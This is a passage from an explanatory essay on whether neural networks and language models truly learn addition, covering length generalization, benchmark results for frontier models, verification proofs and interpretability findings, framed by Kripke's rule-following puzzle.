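Ibrahimli and colleagues trained one-layer networks with this kind of stopping rule. They used no position encoding, column labels or scratchpad, but they wrote all numbers with the units digit first. Networks trained on up to 10, 20 and 40 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 13, 34 and 72 digits, respectively. A version with a fixed 40 loops learned the training lengths but did far worse on longer sums, although they trained only one such network.

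The networks used more loops for later digits of the answer, and the number of loops kept rising past the training range, as one would expect from a network that works through the columns in order. But accuracy still declined eventually, and the researchers think this can happen before the network runs out of loops. For example, its use of the loops may drift as the numbers get longer.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, separated errors in stopping from errors in the repeated step. They trained looped transformers on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. For each test sum, they recorded the network's answer when it stopped and whether any number of loops, up to two more than the number of digits, would have given the right answer.

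| Number of loops in training | Right after some number of loops | Right where the network stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| One per digit, varied at random by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% |

With a fixed 20 loops, the networks passed through the right answer about twice as often as they stopped on it. Learned stopping closed most of that gap, but the networks still got 55% of the longer sums wrong at every loop count tried, mainly because of a fault in the repeated step itself. Learned stopping also made separate training runs more alike, but on a copying task the runs agreed more closely on a computation that did worse on long strings.

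*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) gives further evidence that looping is not enough to teach the rule. It tested ordinary looped transformers trained on expressions with brackets nested one or two deep, and gave them the correct depth at test time. On one task, accuracy still fell from 100% at depth two to 10% at depth three. Repeating a step the right number of times does not help if the network's step works only on inputs like those it was trained on.

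A small network of a very different design has gone much further. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained it to add on a grid. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. It learned by imitating a program that adds correctly. The training data included what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

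The network trained on 225 decimal sums with numbers of at most three digits, then added numbers of up to 2,450 digits without error in the tests. For multiplication, it generalized from five digits to 180. In both cases the researchers stopped only because the computer ran out of memory.

Each length was tested on only ten random pairs and the 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777…7 + 333…3. These repeated-digit pairs produce a carry in every column or in none, so they never test a long run of nines that has to pass on a carry from the right. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether any two agents of this kind always behave alike. This does not rule out a proof about one particular agent, but they rely on tests.

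### Where the leading models stand

The largest commercial models write their own long scratchpads when they reason. Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) gave ten language models the same 220 problems at the end of October 2026, without tools and with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows how many of 20 problems some of the models got right when they reasoned in writing.

| Model | Sums, 30 digits | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits |
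|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The three leading models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or products of up to 20 digits. The missed carries and misaligned columns that Bie and colleagues found at such lengths in 2025 models no longer appeared. The prompt may explain part of the change, since Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer. The samples are also small. A model that gets 5% of sums wrong would still get 20 out of 20 about a third of the time.

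Models have also improved at answering without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right this way. Small models still fail on much easier problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has under a billion weights, got none of Mohsenvand's ten-digit sums right, with or without written reasoning.

At 300 and 1,000 digits, the models still failed in two ways. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and well within the token limit, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits and no sign that they were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon and most of the open-weight models mostly ran out of tokens. A model that copied out the remaining digits at every step would need almost a million digits for a 1,000-digit sum, so only a more compact method fits the limit. Running out of tokens shows only that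 a model's method was too long or that the model failed to stop.

### Does using a calculator count?

Models can avoid most of these errors by running code. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program for the sum and did far better than any model working without code. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

A person who adds two 1,000-digit numbers on a computer still means addition by "+", but we say so largely because she can also add short numbers by hand and would object if the computer gave 5 for 68 + 57. Pressing the right key shows only that she knows which operation the question calls for. Similarly, a model's correct answers from a calculator show that it can choose the right tool and enter the numbers, but they are no evidence of how its own weights would extend addition to new cases. A better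 test would be to give the model a calculator that gives correct sums up to some length but drops the leading digits of longer ones, and see whether the model rejects the wrong answers.

The model also has to extend a rule about when to use the tool. If it used a calculator for short sums and guessed at long ones, the model and calculator together would compute something quus-like even though the calculator never made an error. Mohsenvand gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, four examples of how to request an exact calculation, and it then requested one in only 81% of the cases that needed it. Further training raised this to 99%.

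If a model delegates a sum to a calculator, Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the calculator adds, a question he has already asked about machines. He can also ask why the "+" in the model's code means the same as the "+" in the user's question.

### The same doubt about each step

The sceptic's doubt about counting and carrying also applies to scratchpads. If a network trains on scratchpads with up to ten steps, those scratchpads fit the instruction "write the carry into the next step, up to the tenth" as well as they fit the same instruction without a limit. A second scratchpad could spell out how to perform each step of the first, but its training examples would also be finite, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about them.

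When Barman and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B with the column method, it often wrote the wrong carries. Their small transformers still failed on long lists after training on intermediate states. Mohsenvand proves that if each step can read all the earlier ones, as in an ordinary scratchpad, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a network will be right at every length.

The proof builds a network that passes any given set of tests and fails later. It starts with a network that correctly tracks which of two states it is in, such as carry or no carry. Let R be the lead of the correct state's logit over the wrong one's. The proof then adds an attention head that raises the wrong state's logit by this amount:

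4Rk / (3M + 5 + n)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, k is how many of them are inputs rather than states, and M is the length of the longest test. Since k is at most n, and n is at most M during testing, the head always adds less than R, and the network passes every test. On longer strings, the amount the head adds keeps growing. If half of the tokens are inputs, it exceeds R once n is greater than 3M + 5, and the network starts to output the wrong state. The network therefore computes a quus-like function with ordinary transformer parts. Training may never produce such a head, but a perfect test score doesn't rule it out.

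### Checking every case

The proof depends on the network being able to read its earlier steps, so Mohsenvand built a system in which it cannot. An ordinary program lays out the sum on a grid and shows a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time, as a picture of three cells: the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. The network outputs the column's total or a signal to stop. The program writes down the result, then shows the network the next column's three cells, with no record of the earlier columns.

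The carry cell is either blank or 1, and each of the two digit cells is either blank or one of ten digits, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. These are the 200 cases of the column step, 40 in which one number has no digits left, and two in which neither number has any left. Mohsenvand tested the network on all 242, and it got every one right.

It follows that the system is right at every length. If every step so far has been correct, the grid is correct, so the next picture is one of the 242, and the network will get that one right too. This answers the doubt about the eleventh step, because the network cannot distinguish it from the tenth. The system also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with other models.

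Together, the network and the program add numbers of any length, but the network itself has learned only a table and when to stop. It trained on all 242 pictures, so it never had to extend addition to a case it had not seen. The program lines up the columns and moves from one to the next, so the people who wrote it supplied the repetition that the sceptic asks about.

Mohsenvand's computer-checked proof assumes that the program shows the network only pictures from the table and that the written procedure gives the sum. The program tests the first assumption as it runs. The result also depends on the hardware, since different chips round numbers differently. The correct output's logit was at least 3.02 higher than any other, so the answers stay correct as long as no logit changes by 1.51 or more. The largest change in Mohsenvand's tests was 1.09, when the network processed several pictures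 at once, but those tests covered only a sample of the possible combinations. Something must also turn the question into a sum first, and a version of the model trained for conversation set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems.

The sceptic can accept the whole check and still object. The check compares the network's outputs with 242 answers that people wrote down as correct, and it relies on a program that people wrote to repeat the step. It shows which function the system computes, as far as the hardware can be trusted, but it assumes that those people meant plus.

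## Is there an addition algorithm inside the network, or a set of heuristics?

Two networks can give the same answer to every sum in the training range and still work differently. One might add digit by digit, carrying as needed, while the other combines shortcuts that each help with only some sums. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have looked for this difference in the internal values of small networks and large language models.

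A pattern in those values may not affect the answer, so researchers also intervene on the network. In ablation, they switch off part of the network and see which answers change. In patching, they copy internal values from one sum into the network's run on another. If those values represent a carry, copying them from a sum with a carry into a sum without one should make the next digit 1 too large.

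### A circuit for carries

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. Each network handled numbers of one fixed length, between 5 and 15 digits. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. They cannot have memorized the answers, since there are ten billion possible five-digit addition questions and a training run used at most four million examples.

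The networks write the leading digit first, so they need the carries before they start. According to Quirke and colleagues, the accurate ones compute two things for each column with digits a and b:

- the last digit of the column's total, (a + b) mod 10
- a carry value, which is 1 if the total is at least 10, 0 if it is at most 8, and "uncertain" if it is exactly 9

A column whose digits sum to 9 is uncertain and takes its carry from the column to its right, except in the units column, where a sum of 9 gives a carry of 0. For 68 + 57, the units give 5 and a carry of 1, and the tens give 1 and a carry of 1. Adding the carry from the units makes the tens digit 2, so the answer is 125. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9, so they are uncertain until the carry from the units settles them. An earlier one-layer network had no value for uncertain columns and answered 901 instead of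 1,001 for 555 + 446.

To test whether this circuit performs the addition, the researchers kept only 48 of the 152 parts of a five-digit network and replaced the rest with their average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of replacement. With a random set of 48 parts, it kept none. In patching experiments on four other networks, changing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit and no others. The researchers did not establish that any single part selects the deciding column.

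The parts of this circuit operate at particular positions in the string. A network trained on five-digit numbers has no parts for a sixth column, so we should expect it to fail on longer numbers even though its method for carrying is correct.

### Circles and rough sizes

A large language model often reads 68 as a single token, so it has no digit columns to line up. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of new sums right.

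They found that the model represents numbers partly by periodic features, internal quantities whose values repeat as the number grows. For example, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10) depend only on the last digit of n, and together they place n on a circle, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. Features with long periods change slowly and indicate a number's rough size. For 68 + 57, the slow features would favour answers near 125 and the features with period 10 would favour answers ending in 5, such as 115, 125 and 135, so the two combined would favour 125.

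The researchers checked this by filtering out one kind of feature at a time. Removing the slow features from the layers that process each token separately reduced accuracy to 36%. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so their last digits were still right. Removing the fast features from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Each filter damaged the part of the answer that the account predicts.

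The model learned these features from training on ordinary text. A GPT-2 XL trained on the same sums from random weights lacked them and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when it started with a pretrained model's vectors for numbers. In this case the bias towards plus came from text, and no designer had to label the columns.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to Quirke and colleagues' summary, the model combines lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size. A review of the paper describes one table entry, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, that entry and an estimate in the nineties are enough to give 95.

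Combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit will not work for long numbers. The estimate has to be within 5 of the answer to pick out the right number with that last digit. That requires an error below 1% for an answer near 500, and below 0.001% for an answer near 500,000. To add long numbers, a model also needs exact information about the other digits, or it must add the numbers in pieces and pass carries between them.

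### A bag of heuristics or an addition module?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems whose numbers and answers were at most about 1,000. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce nearly all of the model's performance on each operation. Each neuron responds to some inputs and raises the scores of some answers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single pattern determines the answer, but the neurons' combined effect usually gives the right answer the highest score.

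When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. With no neurons switched off, the problems the model got wrong matched more heuristics on average than the problems it got right, but the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

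Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more organization in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the model. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers traced the adding to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle of a different period. For 68 + 57, the positions are:

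| Period of the circle | 68 | 57 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| 50 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| 100 | 68 | 57 | 25 |

Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. When the researchers left those 28 on and switched off all the others of this kind in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. They then copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model answered February. Copying the internal result of the months question into an unrelated sum made it answer 14.

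The copying also showed that the model sometimes computed the correct sum but still gave a wrong answer. It gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, although its internal result was the correct 30 (10 for October plus 20). This happened in 63% of the tests on months questions that it got wrong, and in these cases the error came from turning the sum into a month. The view that a network has the rule but cannot carry it out needs evidence of this kind, because the copying reveals a correct sum without teaching the model anything.

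However, the circles can't represent the hundreds digit, because every period in the table divides 100. For example, 25 and 125 have the same position on all six circles. The circles alone would therefore compute (x + y) mod 100, which is quus-like because someone who had only seen totals below 100 couldn't tell it from addition. Since Llama usually gets larger totals right too, something else must supply the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues saw signs of this ambiguity when they copied results from questions about months into sums. The model then favoured 114 as well as 14, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit.

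Other tests suggest that the circles are only part of the mechanism. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, acknowledges that researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to steer the model's answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the circles. The same Llama model correctly answered every months question with a sum of at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. Fine-tuning on sums up to 24 raised this to 71.9% and made the circles more regular. Most of the gain was on sums up to 36. Copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, so the fine-tuning must have changed something else that mattered.

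The bag of heuristics and the addition module may partly be two descriptions of the same thing. Feucht and colleagues found one neuron that responds when both numbers are even and another that responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with the other groups of neurons they help solve a smaller problem exactly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also reports ordered stages of computation in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Smaller models may lack this order, since Barman and colleagues' probe could barely read the last digit from a 1B Llama without extra number training.

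Both accounts concern short numbers, and neither explains how a model carries from one group of digits to the next. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models anticipate a carry by looking only one digit ahead. One digit is not enough to work out the hundreds digit of 445 + 555, because the tens column totals 9 and whether it carries depends on the units column. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compared how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of different lengths and concluded that the model had not learned a general rule.

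### Tests from the outside

Someone who has the rule for addition should be able to apply it to unfamiliar symbols and get the same total whichever number comes first. Yan, Lu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 on both, with numbers of up to twenty digits, in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025).

The first test replaced each digit with another symbol, such as Y for 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning did not carry over from one notation to the other. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on sums written in symbols, its accuracy on those sums rose from 0.6% to 31%, but its accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 83% to zero.

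Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule. The interpretability findings suggest a narrower conclusion. The periodic features belong to the tokens for numbers, and the letter Y doesn't have them. A model must translate the symbols before it can use its usual mechanism, and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.57% on the translation. So the test shows that the models' method depends on the notation, but it gives little evidence of what the method is. Models trained to reason in writing, which gives them a chance to translate the symbols first, did better. Accuracy at adding digits within columns fell from 74% to under 1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 69% to 43% for a 70B Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

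The second test swapped the order of the two numbers. Llama 3.1 70B got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of ten attempts for 4,546 of 50,000 pairs, and in all ten attempts for 253. A person who adds in columns and sometimes slips will also occasionally get 27 + 48 right and 48 + 27 wrong, so only the 253 stable cases, about 0.5% of the pairs, are hard to explain as chance slips.

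Finally, the researchers put rules for addition and worked examples into the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. But one version of the prompt slightly improved a Llama model's score, and a stated rule helped Qwen3-32B with the longest sums in Barman and colleagues' test. A prompt can interfere with a model's existing method of adding, whether that method is an algorithm or a set of heuristics.

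### Algorithms that stop and tables that are complete

These studies tend to distinguish algorithms from heuristics by whether they generalize. The carry circuit is a counterexample, because it performs an exact procedure but only for a fixed number of columns.

Addition modulo 113 is the opposite case. The only inputs are the numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer solved this task by rotation. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer c this score, for some whole number k:

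cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. Combining several values of k makes the correct remainder stand out more clearly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts that the network first memorized its training examples, then learned the general method, and finally removed what it had memorized.

A complete table of answers for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs would do as well as the rotation, because the domain has no longer numbers on which the table could fail. Once someone has checked every pair, there is none left on which a quus-like function could differ. Knowing how the network works helps explain how it handled pairs missing from its training, but isn't needed to determine whether it is right about the whole domain.

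The column step in school addition is a closed domain of this kind, with 200 cases. A child who has memorized that 8 + 7 is 15 is still adding if she uses the same table for every column and keeps going until the digits run out.

### Two matters of degree

We can therefore ask how much of the computation the columns share, and whether the number of steps can grow with the length of the numbers, instead of asking whether the network uses an algorithm or heuristics.

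| System | What the columns share | Can the steps grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of whole sums | Nothing | No |
| Heuristics or addition module in Llama | Little, since it handles a whole short number at once | Not within the mechanism itself |
| Carry circuit of Quirke and colleagues | The same kind of step, at separate places in the string | Only up to the trained length |
| Transformer with column labels | Largely one step for all columns | Up to the highest trained label |
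| Mohsenvand's network and program | One table of 242 cases | Yes, as long as the program can run |
| Person adding on paper | One table of 200 cases | Yes, as long as time and paper last |

We need to ask both whether the network uses the same step at every place and whether it can repeat that step as many times as the sum requires. A network could use one step for the units, tens and hundreds and then stop, which would produce the dropped digits that Xu and colleagues observed. A looped network can take as many steps as it needs and still fail because the step itself is faulty. In the case of Shintani's carry flag, the places don't all share the same step, since the hundreds place follows its own rule.

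The account also suggests an experiment to test whether the columns share a single addition step. Researchers could retrain a network to give 4 instead of 5 as the last digit of 8 + 7, using only sums in which those digits are in the units column, and then test it on 80 + 70. The mistake should also appear in the tens column if the columns share one step, but should stay in the units column if each has its own. Measuring accuracy before the retraining cannot distinguish these two kinds of network, because both give the right answers.

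On this account, there is no exact point at which a network acquires the rule for addition, and the same seems true of people. A child who can add two-digit numbers but loses track with three-digit ones has part of the method, and we can identify which part.

### Redescribing the mechanism

Kripke's sceptic will say that a mechanism can be reinterpreted as easily as a list of answers. Suppose researchers conclude that a group of neurons computes the remainder on division by 10. Their observations might equally fit the claim that it computes this remainder for numbers below 57 and something else for 57 and above.

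This is a practical worry for some of the findings. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if its strongest responses overlapped with the heuristic's pattern by more than 60%. At that threshold, a rival description such as "even and below 57" could easily fit a neuron as well as "even" does. They acknowledge that the categories are ones people found easy to recognize.

The worry is easier to answer for the mechanism as a whole. A model that reads each number up to 1,000 as one token has about a million pairs to add, and a researcher can run them all. Researchers can also learn things from interventions that they can't learn from the answers. To compute quus, a network must have some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers can look for that part and switch it off. They can also use the mechanism to predict where the network is likely to depart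 from addition before anyone has seen it do so, as with the circles and totals that differ by 100.

These methods can rule out particular quus-like functions for the inputs a network can take. But the network's workings, like those of Kripke's machines, give no reason to call its answers right or wrong.
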